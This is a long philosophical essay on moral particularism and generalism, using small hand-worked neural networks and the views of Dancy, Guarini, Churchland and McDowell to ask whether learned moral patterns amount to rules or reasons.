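# Neural networks as models of context-sensitive moral judgment, and the gap between learned patterns and stated reasons

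## Background: moral particularism and how neural networks learn

Moral particularism is the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on moral principles. Its rival, generalism, is the view that moral judgment does depend on principles, whether or not the person judging can state them. The philosopher R. M. Hare named particularism in 1963, and Jonathan Dancy has since been its main defender. Neural networks later became part of the debate because they learn to sort cases from examples without being given a rule.

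### One killing, three verdicts

If most people knew only that Jill killed Jack, they would call the killing wrong. If they learned that Jack was attacking her and that she killed him to save her own life, they would call it permissible. If they then learned that a shove would have stopped him, they would call it wrong again.

In an example adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the rule "killing is wrong" needs an exception for self-defence, and the revised rule needs another for excessive self-defence. Particularists suspect that such rules will always need further exceptions.

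How much damage this does depends on what kind of rule "killing is wrong" is. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher who trained a small neural network on cases like this, distinguishes two kinds. A total standard has no exceptions. If killing is always wrong and Jill killed Jack, it follows that she did wrong, whatever else is true of the case. A contributory (or "pro tanto") standard fixes only whether a feature counts for or against an act. Killing counts against the act, self-defence counts for it, and the verdict depends on which weighs more. Some philosophers also give each feature a fixed weight. Guarini uses a weaker version, in which the direction stays the same but the weight can vary from case to case.

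So the three verdicts on Jill rule out "killing is wrong" as a total standard but not as a contributory one. A generalist can hold that killing counted against her all three times and that self-defence outweighed it once. W. D. Ross defended a theory of this kind in 1930. It has a short list of duties, such as keeping promises and showing gratitude, that always count the same way, but no general rule for settling conflicts between them.

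To go further than Ross, particularists need a claim about a feature's valence, the direction in which it counts, for or against an act. Atomism is the view that a feature that is a reason in one case keeps its valence in every other. Holism of reasons is the denial of atomism, so a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. As Berker (2007) explains in *Particular Reasons*, particularists claim that *every* non-moral feature that gives a reason in one possible context gives the opposite reason or no reason in some other possible context.

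Particularists use mostly everyday examples to show that reasons change with context. Borrowing a book from Jack gives Jill a reason to return it to him, but not if he stole it from the library. Cold weather is a reason to wear a coat, but McNaughton and Rawling, in *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, imagine a visitor to Moscow who hopes to impress some hardy hosts. For this visitor, the cold is a reason to leave the coat behind. Dancy's favourite example is about belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who knows they have taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy argues that if reasons for belief and everyday reasons for action shift like this, it would be strange for moral reasons alone to follow a different logic.

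*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a Harvard course handout, points out that some theorists of knowledge would describe the drug case differently. They would say that the red look is still a weak reason to believe the object is red, but that knowing about the drug outweighs it.

It is also unclear how far holism extends. McNaughton and Rawling are sympathetic to much of it, but they think that causing someone undeserved harm counts against an act in every case. Dancy has conceded, as Berker notes, that a privileged few reasons of this kind may exist. Partly for that reason, Dancy's later definition of particularism denies only that moral thought needs principles, not that they exist. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, complains that this claim is too easy to defend if taken literally, since it is also possible to type a novel with one's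 elbows. The question worth arguing about is whether people can judge *well* without principles.

### Reasons, and what switches them on and off

If a feature can lose its force, something must take the force away. Dancy's most useful contribution may be the vocabulary for this.

Suppose Jill has promised to lend Jack her car. The promise is a reason to lend it, but if Jack got the promise by threatening her, then in Dancy's view it gives her no reason to do so. The absence of threats is an enabler, a condition that must hold for the promise to count as a reason, rather than a second reason for lending. The threat is a disabler. Other features, called intensifiers and attenuators, make a reason stronger or weaker.

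One joke can show the whole set. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the reason for making a remark is that it is funny. An audience that will enjoy it enables that reason. If the remark is also offensive, this may disable it. If the mood in the room is too sombre, the reason gets stronger. (An attenuator is easy to supply: half the room has heard the joke before.)

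Disabling a reason is different from outweighing it. An outweighed promise still counts in favour of lending the car, so Jill might owe Jack an apology if she doesn't, whereas a disabled promise no longer counts. The verdict can be "don't lend the car" in both cases, so the verdict alone doesn't show whether the promise was outweighed or disabled. This makes it hard to infer reasons from behaviour, in people or in machines.

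Generalists can reply by including the enablers in the reason. Then what favours lending the car is that Jill promised *freely*, and that reason never changes valence. They can also add the condition that the thing promised isn't immoral. Dancy answers that the expanded formula is no longer a reason for doing anything, and only guarantees that there is a reason somewhere inside it. The Harvard handout objects that generalists never agreed to separate the favouring feature from the enabling one. It also notes that it is difficult to think of more than three or four enablers for any of Dancy's cases, which is more awkward for particularists because a person could memorize a list that short.

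Holism by itself does not establish particularism, because the way reasons vary with context might follow a rule that someone could write down. Kant arguably held such a view. On one reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in favour of the act when the happiness is consistent with the moral law and counts for nothing otherwise, so the reason's valence varies but a strict principle determines how.

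To close the gap, particularists usually add that no finite formula captures how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. Berker objects that "reason" loses its meaning once both its sources and its effects vary without limit. The same would happen to "pull" in a physics where no statable law described how one body's pull on another changes with every other body nearby, or how the separate pulls add up to a total motion. The objection threatens the attempt to argue against moral principles in terms of reasons and their weights, but it leaves open whether such principles exist.

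Another objection to particularism is that if a feature that mattered in one case need not matter in the next, it is unclear what anyone can learn from past cases. Dancy considers three complaints about the rationality of particularist judgment and calls this one the hardest. An adolescent who sees, in one painful case, why tact matters can go on to be tactful elsewhere, and the generalist can readily explain this by saying that the adolescent has extracted a principle. Dancy answers that past cases teach a person what to look out for and the ways a feature can matter, without settling whether or how it will matter next time. This answer describes what the learner acquires but doesn't supply a mechanism for acquiring it. Guarini reports that when critics pressed the point, Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules.

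### How a network reaches a verdict

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit holds one number, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that multiplies the value passing along it. A unit adds up the weighted values it receives and applies a fixed operation to the total. A common operation keeps the total if it is above zero and otherwise gives zero. Input units hold a description of the case, and an output unit holds the verdict. The units in between are called hidden units because nobody sets their values from outside.

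A network for Jill's case can be small enough to work through by hand. It has three inputs: killing, self-defence, and doing more than was needed. Each is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The network also has two hidden units, A and B, which use the cut-off at zero.

- Killing feeds A with a weight of 1.
- Self-defence feeds B with a weight of 1, and doing more than was needed feeds B with a weight of −1.
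- The output is −1 times A plus 2 times B. As in Guarini's network, the target is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

For the killing in self-defence, A receives an input of 1 and takes the value 1. B's only input is 1, from self-defence, so it also takes the value 1. The output is −1 + 2 = 1, which means permissible. This calculation is one forward pass, and the other two cases are calculated the same way.

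| Case | Inputs | Hidden units A and B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1 |
| She does it in self-defence | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| She does more than was needed | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | −1 |

On its own, the last input leaves the output at 0, because B receives −1 and stays at zero. That seems right, since a generous tip is also more than was needed. But when self-defence is present, the last input cancels the effect of self-defence, which makes it a disabler in Dancy's sense, built from two weights and a cut-off.

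Without hidden units, the network can no longer represent the disabler. A plain weighted sum can still match all three verdicts, with weights of −1, 2 and −2, but doing more than was needed then counts equally against every act, including a generous tip. A weighted sum is atomistic because it gives each feature a fixed valence and strength. A network needs hidden units to model holism because they let the effect of one feature depend on another.

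### How a network learns

The weights above were set by hand, but a real network gets its weights from training. Suppose the weight from "more than was needed" to B starts at −0.5 instead of −1, and the network is given the case of excessive force. A holds 1. B receives 1 − 0.5 and holds 0.5. The output is −1 + (2 × 0.5) = 0, which is no verdict. The target was −1, so the output is too high by 1.

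Which way should the weight move? Raising it by 0.01 would raise B by 0.01 and the output by 0.02, so it has to come down. The standard correction multiplies the error by the influence that the weight has on the output, here 2, and then by a small learning rate, here 0.1, so that no single case changes too much:

new weight = −0.5 − (0.1 × 1 × 2) = −0.7

With the new weight, B's value is 0.3 and the output is −0.4. Another round changes the weight to −0.82 and the output to −0.64. In practice, the weights usually start at random values, and training adjusts them all at once, going through the whole set of cases many times. Guarini acknowledges that people write rules for this process, but those rules are for doing sums and correcting errors, and none is about killing.

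Somebody chose −1 as the target label for excessive force, and the same arithmetic would have trained the network equally well towards 1.

### Cases as points in a space

With two hidden units, each case can be plotted as a point on a graph, using the units' values as coordinates. The plain killing is at (1, 0) and the killing in self-defence is at (1, 1). During the corrections just described, the killing with excessive force moved from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.3) to (1, 0.18), approaching the plain killing's position.

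The sheet is the network's state space, in which each possible pattern of hidden activity is a point and the distance between points can represent how dissimilar they are. In the inputs, excessive self-defence is closer to ordinary self-defence, from which it differs in one feature, than to plain killing, from which it differs in two. After training, its distance from plain killing in the state space has shrunk to zero. No one specified which cases resemble each other, and the grouping is a by-product of learning to give the right verdicts.

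Guarini's network has 24 hidden units, so its state space has 24 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but a computer can measure distances in it. In a space with many dimensions, typical instances of a category may gather in one region, known as a prototype. But there are several ways to measure distance, and they can give different neighbours for the same case. Guarini knew of no evidence about which of them, if any, matches the way people compare moral cases.

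Jill's network receives the whole case at once. Guarini's recurrent network receives a case one phrase at a time, much as people usually hear a story, starting with the agent and the act and ending with the motive or the consequence. After each phrase, the network copies the values of its hidden units into a set of context units, which feed back into the hidden units along with the next phrase. Suppose "kills" sets one hidden unit to 1, and the copy returns through a weight of 0.8. When the next phrase arrives, that unit starts with 0.8 from "kills", plus whatever the new phrase adds. The network is therefore in a different state when it receives "in self-defence" after "kills" than after "allows to die", and the order of the phrases becomes part of the context.

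### Three things called a reason

If a juror votes to convict Jill in the version where a shove would have stopped Jack, "the reason" for the vote could mean three different things.

A juror's "reason" for judging that Jill acted wrongly can mean three things. The normative reason is the feature that makes the act wrong, which is that she killed a man when she did not have to. This is a fact about what Jill did, and it would hold even if the whole jury missed it. The operative reason is the feature of the case that produced the juror's judgment. Ideally it is the same feature, but it might be that Jill looked bored in the dock. The stated reason is whatever the juror says in support of the vote, such as "She could have run away." It may be sincere and sensible even if it played no part in producing the judgment.

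McNaughton and Rawling draw a related distinction between metal fatigue, which is the reason a bridge collapsed, and cold weather, which is a reason to wear a coat. The fatigue only causes the collapse, while the cold counts in favour of wearing the coat. They add that a person can be wrong about the second kind of reason by misjudging the weather or by failing to see that cold weather is a reason to wear a coat. Garrett Cullity, in the opening paper of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), argues that normative and operative reasons cannot be completely separate, because nothing is a normative reason unless awareness of it could move a rational person to act. This condition still allows a juror to be aware of a normative reason and not be moved by it.

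Holism is a thesis about normative reasons. Experiments that change a network's inputs and check whether its output changes reveal operative reasons, the features that influence its verdicts. A network in which the effect of one feature depends on the others therefore shows that this kind of context sensitivity can be built and perhaps learned. It does not show that morality itself has that structure, because a network trained on a bigoted judge's verdicts could be just as sensitive to context.

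Jill's network does not produce stated reasons. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, treats the state space of such a network as structured by implicit reasons, but accepts that the network on its own cannot represent or offer reasons, to itself or to anyone else. A language model does produce sentences that give reasons, but we have to test whether these are the reasons behind its judgments.

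Dancy's suggestion about networks therefore raises three questions. Can networks that learn from cases capture context-sensitive moral judgment, including in cases unlike those they trained on? What do they lack as moral learners, given that they may be trained entirely on other people's verdicts? And how does a learned pattern become a reason that the learner can state and defend? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* defines moral reasoning as active or explicit thinking in which people take responsibility for how they assess their reasons. Changing a weight from −0.5 to −0.7 is not moral reasoning in this sense, and what would have to be added is an open question.

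## Churchland's argument that moral knowledge is trained recognition

Paul Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, argues that a network can learn moral judgment, since every competent adult's brain is a network that has done so. He defends connectionism, the view that networks of simple units carry out our thinking and that learning sets the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them. Churchland first used the idea to explain scientific knowledge, and in 1998 he extended it to ethics in detail. On his account, morally competent adults have acquired skills for recognizing what is going on between people and responding to it, rather than a stored code of conduct. These skills reside in the weights of the connections in their brains.

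### From faces to wrongs

Churchland takes his model from a network that recognizes faces in photographs. Its outputs indicate whether a photograph shows a face, whether the face is male or female and, for a handful of people, whose face it is. During training, the network receives several different photographs of each person.

Training divides the network's state space into one region for the patterns of hidden activity that faces produce and another for everything else. The face region splits again into male and female regions, which contain a small "hot spot", or prototype, for each person the network has learned to name. DeMoss explains in *Aristotle, Connectionism, and the Morally Excellent Brain* that researchers locate a prototype by averaging the hidden patterns for all the relevant cases in the training set. A new photograph of Bill, even a poor one, then produces a pattern close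 to Bill's average, and the network gives his name.

Churchland applies the same structure to morality. The first border in the space separates actions that matter morally from those that don't. Among those that matter, another border separates bad actions from praiseworthy ones, and the region for bad actions contains smaller regions for lying, cheating, betraying, stealing, tormenting and murdering. Similar vices are close together, and vices are far from virtues.

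Churchland published a drawing of this space, with three axes standing in for a very large number, and labelled it conjectural. The map of faces describes what training does to an actual network, but the map of morals is a guess about what the same measurements would show for moral categories in a brain. Casebeer (2001), in *Natural Ethical Facts*, a dissertation that Churchland supervised, reprints a version of the drawing and says that it has no empirical basis. Churchland does cite patients whose moral perception or conduct changed after brain damage, but those cases bear on which parts of the brain moral perception and conduct depend on, not on how the brain arranges moral categories.

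Casebeer suggests replacing the guess with data. Researchers could train a network on people's moral responses and then apply principal components analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most. On this view, particularists and their opponents disagree about the shape of moral state space. Particularists expect it to be fragmented and misshapen, while their opponents expect a few directions to organize it.

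This measurement would test only part of particularism. A tidy state space might count against the claim that no finite formula connects reasons to verdicts, but it would not count against holism. In Jill's network, the three killings all lie on one straight line, which is about as tidy as a state space can be, yet doing more than was needed still works as a disabler.

If the region for lying in Churchland's hierarchy is wholly inside the region for bad acts, then every act that the brain recognizes as a lie is bad, and lying has a fixed valence. Churchland doesn't discuss this consequence. Particularists would object that a lie told in a game of bluff is no worse for being a lie. Churchland could answer that a bluff produces a pattern some way from the prototype for lying, in which case "lying" on his map means something like wrongful deceit. That would be compatible with holism as Berker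 describes it, which concerns non-moral features such as saying what one believes to be false. Churchland's map allows such a feature to place an act among the lies in one context and among party games in another.

### Perceiving, doubting and arguing

In the 2015 paper *Rules*, Churchland imagines an eight-year-old in a classroom at lunchtime who sees Johnny trying to slip a banana out of the bag next to Michael. The scene produces a pattern of activity in the child's eyes, and several layers of connections transform it until a deeper layer settles into a pattern close to the prototype for theft. For Churchland, settling into that pattern is the moral perception, and the child does not first see a boy and a banana and then infer a theft from a rule about property.

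The prototype includes more than the child can see, so the child now expects that the banana is Michael's, that Michael will be upset, that Johnny has poor self-control and that a noisy row is coming. Within a second, the child might tell Johnny off, grab the banana and give it back, or fetch the teacher, depending partly on how big and mean Johnny is. This reading of the scene could be mistaken. If Michael stole the banana from Johnny earlier, a child who told Johnny off has scolded the victim. As evidence of this builds up, the activity shifts from the region for theft to one that fits better, and the child suddenly feels that they misread the whole scene.

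Churchland does not distinguish between two ways context can change the pattern. Other facts about the case can change it, as the earlier theft does, and so can facts about the observer, such as what they were just thinking about, what they want and where they are looking. Particularists need sensitivity to facts about the case, but sensitivity to the observer's state of mind is often just a source of error. A juror who watched a film about a murderer last night may see Jill's act differently this morning without having learned anything about Jill.

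On Churchland's account, a case is morally ambiguous when it activates more than one prototype and the prototypes call for incompatible actions. Suppose someone has made a trivial but hurtful remark about a friend. Telling the friend would be honest, but keeping quiet would protect their feelings. The pattern of activity can flip between the two prototypes as attention shifts between the honesty and the hurt. The same case can also activate different prototypes in two people with identical moral training, because they bring different information and hopes to it, and so they disagree. If their training gave them different prototypes, Churchland thinks they may struggle even to communicate.

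Churchland therefore thinks that people who argue about morals take turns drawing attention to features of the case and comparing it with cases that nobody disputes, hoping to move the other person's neural activity away from one prototype and towards another. He considers this a better description of moral argument than deducing conclusions from shared premises.

Churchland's example is abortion. One side calls the early fetus a mindless clutch of cells, no more a person than a newly planted acorn is an oak tree. The other side calls it a miniature person and asks why ending its life is acceptable if ending a newborn's is not. Each side can also cite a rule. Defenders of abortion can say that women have a right to control their own reproduction, and opponents can say that innocent persons have a right to go on living. Churchland observes that citing these rules rarely settles anything, because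 the real disagreement is about what the fetus is.

Churchland is right about how many of these arguments go. But whether the fetus is a person matters so much because both sides already accept that killing innocent persons is wrong, and their arguments can depend on that principle even if nobody cites it. Some arguments about abortion also don't depend on how the fetus is classified. In her 1971 defence of abortion, Judith Jarvis Thomson grants for the sake of argument that the fetus is a person, then compares pregnancy to waking up connected to a famous violinist who needs the use of your kidneys for nine months. The comparison fits Churchland's account of how people argue, but it bypasses the question he thinks the debate comes down to.

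Paul Thagard, who builds network models of how beliefs fit together, raises a related objection. In a passage that Casebeer quotes, he grants that accounts based on perception-like networks capture something of how people apply concepts and analogies, but says these accounts neglect deduction and how people fit judgments to goals.

A bigger problem is that moving someone's neural activity towards a prototype is different from giving them a reason to change their mind. A gruesome photograph, a flattering tone or repetition might also move it. Churchland does say that the question is how to categorize the fetus rationally and accurately, and a standard of that kind separates argument from manipulation. But the description of activation doesn't supply that standard, because the distance between two patterns doesn't show which of them fits the facts.

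### The case against rules

In the 2015 paper, Churchland gives three arguments that rules could not be the basis of morality. One is that rules require language, which many social animals lack. An adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant, and will return the food to the infant. Lions share a kill among those that took part in the hunt, with some squabbling over the best bits. Churchland adds a case from his own family. A stroke left Aunt Betty with global aphasia, the loss of all ability to produce or understand language. She could still drive, shop, cook and follow a football game on television. She also comforted tearful children and divided small pastries fairly.

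Aunt Betty's behavior is good evidence that a person can act well without putting a rule into words at the time. It is weaker evidence about where her fairness came from, since she had decades of language before the stroke and had presumably often heard that she ought to share. Sharing pastries is also an easy case. Churchland describes nothing like Jill's use of excessive force, where the verdict depends on whether a shove would have been enough. The chimpanzee is a better example in one respect, because it never had language, but an animal that returns stolen food may only be keeping order, not judging the theft to be wrong.

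Churchland also compares moral expertise to skills that experts can't fully put into words. An experienced basketball player can tell a novice to dribble towards the basket and pass to whichever teammate has the best chance of scoring. The novice could memorise this advice and still play badly, because it leaves out how to dribble, how to spot the chance and how to deceive the defence. Expert pianists and chess players have the same difficulty explaining what they know. Churchland's moral example is Lynn Westmoreland, a congressman who, on a television comedy show, defended the public display of the Ten Commandments but could name only three of them when the host asked. If Westmoreland is a decent man, as Churchland presumes, his decency can't depend on consulting a list he can't remember.

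People can follow a rule without being able to state it, though. Hardly any fluent English speaker would say "a red big ball", but few could state the rule about adjective order that it breaks. Basketball itself has rules that every player can state, such as the one against running with the ball without dribbling, and even the most skilled players have to follow them. Westmoreland remembered "don't lie", "don't steal" and "don't kill", which look more like the rules of basketball than like advice on passing. The comparison with skill is more convincing for things like tact, where the hard part is noticing that someone is embarrassed and finding the right thing to say.

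The remaining argument is about speed. Someone who had memorized 10,000 rules about basketball could not find the relevant one and apply it before the chance was gone. Churchland supports this with arithmetic about chess. If each player has about 30 legal moves, a computer looking ahead two moves and two replies must evaluate 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 sequences. Looking ahead twice as far takes 30⁸, or about 656 billion. At 100 million evaluations a second, one move would take nearly two hours. (Churchland rounds the number up to a trillion and gets about three hours.) Processes in the brain run at no more than about a hundred cycles a second, so people can't be playing chess this way.

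That much is convincing, but the calculation is of sequences of moves, not rules. A chess program can have a small set of rules and still take a long time, because it applies them to an enormous number of possible futures. Someone who applied Ross's short list of duties to the case in front of them would not have to consider so many possibilities.

Churchland's alternative further weakens the argument from speed. He describes a network that reads emotions from faces, with 4,096 input cells, 80 cells in the middle and five outputs for five emotions. The 327,680 connections between the first two layers (4,096 × 80) all work at the same time, which is how a brain with slow parts can recognize an expression in a few tenths of a second. He takes this ratio of five categories to 327,680 connections as typical and calculates that a brain with 100 trillion connections could hold at most about 1.5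 billion prototypes. But a brain that can compare a scene with a billion prototypes at once should also be able to check it against 10,000 rules at once. In Jill's network, hidden unit B is active when there is self-defence and no more force than was needed, which is the condition of a rule, and checking it takes no longer than anything else the network does.

In *Applied Metascience of Neuroethics*, a commentary published alongside Churchland's paper, Boelsen notes that all of these problems assume that rules in the literal sense require a language. This limits what the problems can show, because generalists don't require people to be able to state the principles behind their judgments. They can agree that nobody consults a list of sentences and remain generalists. Boelsen doesn't pursue the point. The commentary fully supports Churchland and is mostly bibliometrics, using keywords to place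 Churchland's paper among fifteen topics in neuroethics.

Churchland thinks language has a role in human morality. Responding to the philosopher Andy Clark in *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition*, Churchland (2009) accepts that moral thinking combines the brain's wordless mechanisms with a social "scaffolding" that is often verbal.

### Aristotle's version

Churchland acknowledges that Aristotle had already described moral knowledge as a set of skills that take years of practice. DeMoss develops the comparison in more detail. Aristotle's good person knows the right ends, wants to pursue them and can see which actions would serve them. For DeMoss, a child's training set is the commands adults give, such as to let Bobby have a turn or give the ball back. The child generalizes from these to a category of fairness, and the weight changes that create the category also create the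 habit of acting on it.

Casebeer adds a biological standard, by which virtues are the skills that help people function well given their evolved needs. For example, a man who moves every few years for work wonders whether to make many casual friends or a few close ones. Casebeer advises a few close ones, because humans evolved in small, intimate groups. This standard provides facts that make moral categories right or wrong, which distances in a state space do not. It also requires an argument that morality is about functioning well in this sense, which Casebeer spends much of the dissertation making.

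DeMoss acknowledges that recognizing a situation may not be enough to select an action. A crab that recognizes food to its right still has to move its pincers in the right way at the right time. DeMoss's human example is a student in a lunch queue who is about to take a ham sandwich but has been reading about animal rights. The student's pattern for "suffering pigs" comes uncomfortably close to the pattern for "suffering persons", which normally disposes the student to help, and the student hesitates. DeMoss counts this as moral insight. But pigs resemble people in many other ways, such as being warm-blooded and sociable. The student has had an insight only if the two patterns are close because of the suffering, and their closeness alone doesn't show that.

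### Sorting a case and seeing what is wrong with it

Churchland (2015) makes a similar point about libraries in *A Skeptical Note on Bibliometrics*, his reply to Boelsen. He warns that grouping publications by their keywords shows which ones have similar concerns without adding any understanding of the topics. The reply does not return to the subject of rules, but the same worry applies to grouping acts. Someone can sort an act as wrong without seeing which feature makes it wrong, and particularist moral perception requires seeing the feature. In the case of Jill's promised car, that means seeing that Jack's threat disabled the promise, not only that she needn't lend the car.

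The small network shows that the ability to judge cases correctly can be separate from the ability to explain the judgments. It classifies both the plain killing and the killing with excessive force correctly, but its hidden units represent them at the same point. In the second case, Jack was attacking Jill and a shove would have stopped him. The hidden units don't preserve that information, so nothing that reads only those units could tell the two cases apart, let alone explain what was wrong in each.

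A network can also sort cases correctly by the wrong feature. Casebeer retells a story, possibly apocryphal, about military researchers who trained a network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It classified the training photographs perfectly but failed on new ones. The photographs of Soviet tanks all came from cloudy days and those of American tanks from sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

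Churchland's best reply is that his categories are much richer than "right" and "wrong". The child in the classroom sees a theft, which includes seeing that the banana belongs to someone else. A brain with separate categories for theft, betrayal and excessive force would represent Jill's two killings differently.

The prototype for theft also includes features that don't make the act wrong, such as the stealth, the poor self-control and the coming row. Taking the banana would still be theft if Johnny snatched it openly or Michael never noticed, but not if Michael had said that Johnny could have it. Churchland can use these variations to support his account. Suppose the child's activity stays near the prototype for theft when the stealth and the row are removed, but moves away when Michael gives permission. Then the child is responding to ownership and consent, and they are the operative reason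 for the judgment, even if the child can't put this into words.

Churchland's treatment of ambiguity also suggests a way to distinguish outweighed reasons from disabled ones. Suppose Johnny takes Michael's penknife because Michael is about to hurt someone with it. If the prototypes for theft and rescue both stay active, and rescue determines the response, the reason against taking the knife has only been outweighed. If the banana turns out to be Johnny's own, the theft prototype should become inactive, because the reason against taking the banana has been disabled. The verdict is "permissible" in both cases, but the patterns of activity in the hidden units might differ. Researchers could look for this difference in a trained network, though Churchland reports no such measurement.

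Even a successful measurement might not satisfy a particularist, because a system can respond selectively to a feature without taking it to be a reason for anything. In McNaughton and Rawling's terms, Michael's ownership might shift the child's neural activity in the way that metal fatigue brings down a bridge, without the child grasping that it counts against what Johnny did. Philosophers who share Churchland's picture of the brain disagree about what else that grasp would take. Daniel Dennett, whom DeMoss quotes, holds that a creature without a natural language cannot pull concepts out of its network and work with them. Churchland thinks that connections feeding a network's activity back into itself would be enough.

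## Whether a pattern that can be learned must be a rule

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think that the way people learn moral concepts refutes particularism. A child learns what theft is from a limited number of thefts and can then recognize new ones. So the thefts must have something in common that the child picks up, and a principle could state it. If this is right, a network that learned right from wrong would be evidence for generalism, and Dancy was unwise to bring networks into the debate.

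### The argument from learning

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) begins with how moral judgments respond to facts. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. They then learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. When they learn that it also caused many more deaths, they judge it wrong again. Each new fact is descriptive, meaning that one can state it without moral terms.

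Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the rest of their case, which has five steps:

1. Moral terms apply to acts because of what the acts are like descriptively.
2. People have finite minds and finite time, so they learn a term such as "wrong" from a finite number of acts.
3. Once they have learned it, they can apply it correctly to acts they have never come across.
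4. The best explanation is that wrong acts share a descriptive pattern, and that learners latch on to it.
5. A principle can connect that pattern with wrongness, so particularists who deny that there is any such pattern are mistaken.

Particularists can accept the first three steps, and most of the dispute is about the fourth. Jackson, Pettit and Smith defend it by arguing that if right acts had nothing in common descriptively, it would be incredible that people apply one word to them so consistently. They also point out that, in moral arguments, defenders of abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who reject contraception as unnatural have to explain why they don't object to spectacles.

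These demands are not enough to support the argument. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy agrees that two cases must differ in some relevant way if they deserve different verdicts. But he doubts that the person judging must be able to turn the difference into a principle that covers every similar case.

The pattern doesn't have to be simple. Wittgenstein thought that games have no feature in common, only overlapping similarities, like the members of a family. Chess and ludo use a board, ludo and roulette depend on luck, and roulette and tennis use a ball. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four have a "disjunctive" feature in common, since each uses a board, depends on luck or uses a ball.

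Chess, ludo, roulette and tennis can be grouped by a list of features, such as dependence on luck, or just by a list of their names. Only the list of features can be applied to a fifth game. Even that list would not work very well, since crossing a busy road also depends on luck. A learner needs a pattern that extends to new cases and picks out the right ones.

### Shapelessness

The best-known denial of step 4 comes from John McDowell. *Shapelessness in Context*, by Väyrynen, examines his 1981 paper in detail. Suppose someone lists many cruel acts and describes each in non-moral terms. McDowell argues that, however long the list, there may be no non-moral way to group exactly those acts together. A person who lacked the concept of cruelty might then be unable to continue the list. Philosophers call this claim shapelessness.

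A class can be shapeless in the vocabulary of physics and have an obvious shape in another vocabulary. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, point out that every tin opener is a physical object, though physics has no category for tin openers. Tin openers share a use, which someone can describe without making any value judgment. Väyrynen makes a similar point about "pain" and "belief", which may have no shape in non-psychological terms. If so, shapelessness is not special to morality, and it is doubtful that it has special consequences there.

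McDowell needs another explanation of how people master moral terms, and his is that they share a "form of life", the same sense of what is funny, what is outrageous and which things are alike. Tsu's example is a Chinese man, no longer young, who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his elderly parents. People who share his culture see this as filial piety. An outsider could watch the dance several times, notice what the performances have in common and still have no idea why anyone would call it pious.

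But the outsider has trouble understanding the neighbours' judgments, while step 4 is about extending them to new cases. After enough examples, the outsider might predict quite accurately what the neighbours will call pious and still find it all baffling.

Väyrynen distinguishes two easily confused claims. The weaker is that someone can know what "cruel" means without knowing a non-moral pattern that fits all cruel acts. The stronger is that no such pattern exists. Only the stronger claim contradicts Jackson, Pettit and Smith, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it. McDowell claims only to remove a "prejudice" against it.

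Networks could test the stronger claim. If a network received only purely descriptive information about acts and could then classify new ones as cruel or not, as competent people do, it would be grouping the acts in a non-moral way, which the claim rules out. Particularists therefore can't easily hold both that cruelty is shapeless in this sense and that a network could learn to recognize it. They could reasonably object, though, that inputs such as "murdered" or "betrayed" aren't purely descriptive.

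### Dancy's answer

Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, responds to the argument that people acquire moral concepts from instances, and that the instances must be similar in ways that only a generalist can accept. This argument is closely related to the argument from learning. Dancy argues that the inference is unsound and suggests neural networks as learners that need no moral rules. Dancy also draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose subjects took less time to identify a robin as a bird than to identify a penguin as one. Tsu argues that if people recognized birds by something that all birds share, it is hard to see why penguins should take longer. Rosch's explanation is that people learn the features of typical birds and compare others with them.

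In his encyclopedia article, Dancy compares moral competence to knowing how to use the word "and". Anyone who thinks "and" simply joins two statements will struggle with "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and "John and Mary lifted the boulder". Competent speakers know a range of contributions the word can make, and they cope with new ones without comparing them to a central case. Dancy thinks a good judge knows in the same way what difference cruelty can make. Generalists can reply that fluent speakers also follow rules few of them could state, such as those for adjective order.

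Networks also weaken an objection to step 4. Tsu, following Jay Garfield, argues that a pattern would have to be short and clear for creatures like us to learn it, yet nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that people may follow a complicated pattern without being able to state it. Tsu replies that they must then explain how anyone learns such a pattern. Network training provides an explanation. The mechanism Dancy recommended to particularists is therefore just as useful to their opponents, and the question becomes whether what a network has learned is a rule.

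### A network in which pleasure changes sides

Pleasure is one of Dancy's examples of a reason that changes valence. It normally makes an act better, but the pleasure a crowd takes in a hanging makes the hanging worse. A neural network with two inputs and one hidden unit is enough to model this reversal.

Let f be 1 if the act gives people pleasure and 0 if it doesn't. Let c be 1 if the pleasure the act offers is pleasure in another's suffering, whether or not anyone feels it, and 0 if it isn't. The hidden unit h is 1 only if f + c exceeds 1.5, so both inputs have to be 1. The score is f − c − 2h, and a higher score means a better act.

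| Case | f | c | h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concert that bores its audience | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A concert that its audience enjoys | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A hanging that bores the crowd | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A hanging that the crowd enjoys | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Pleasure raises the concert's score by 1 but lowers the hanging's by 1, so the context reverses the effect of pleasure. In Jill's network, one feature could cancel another's effect.

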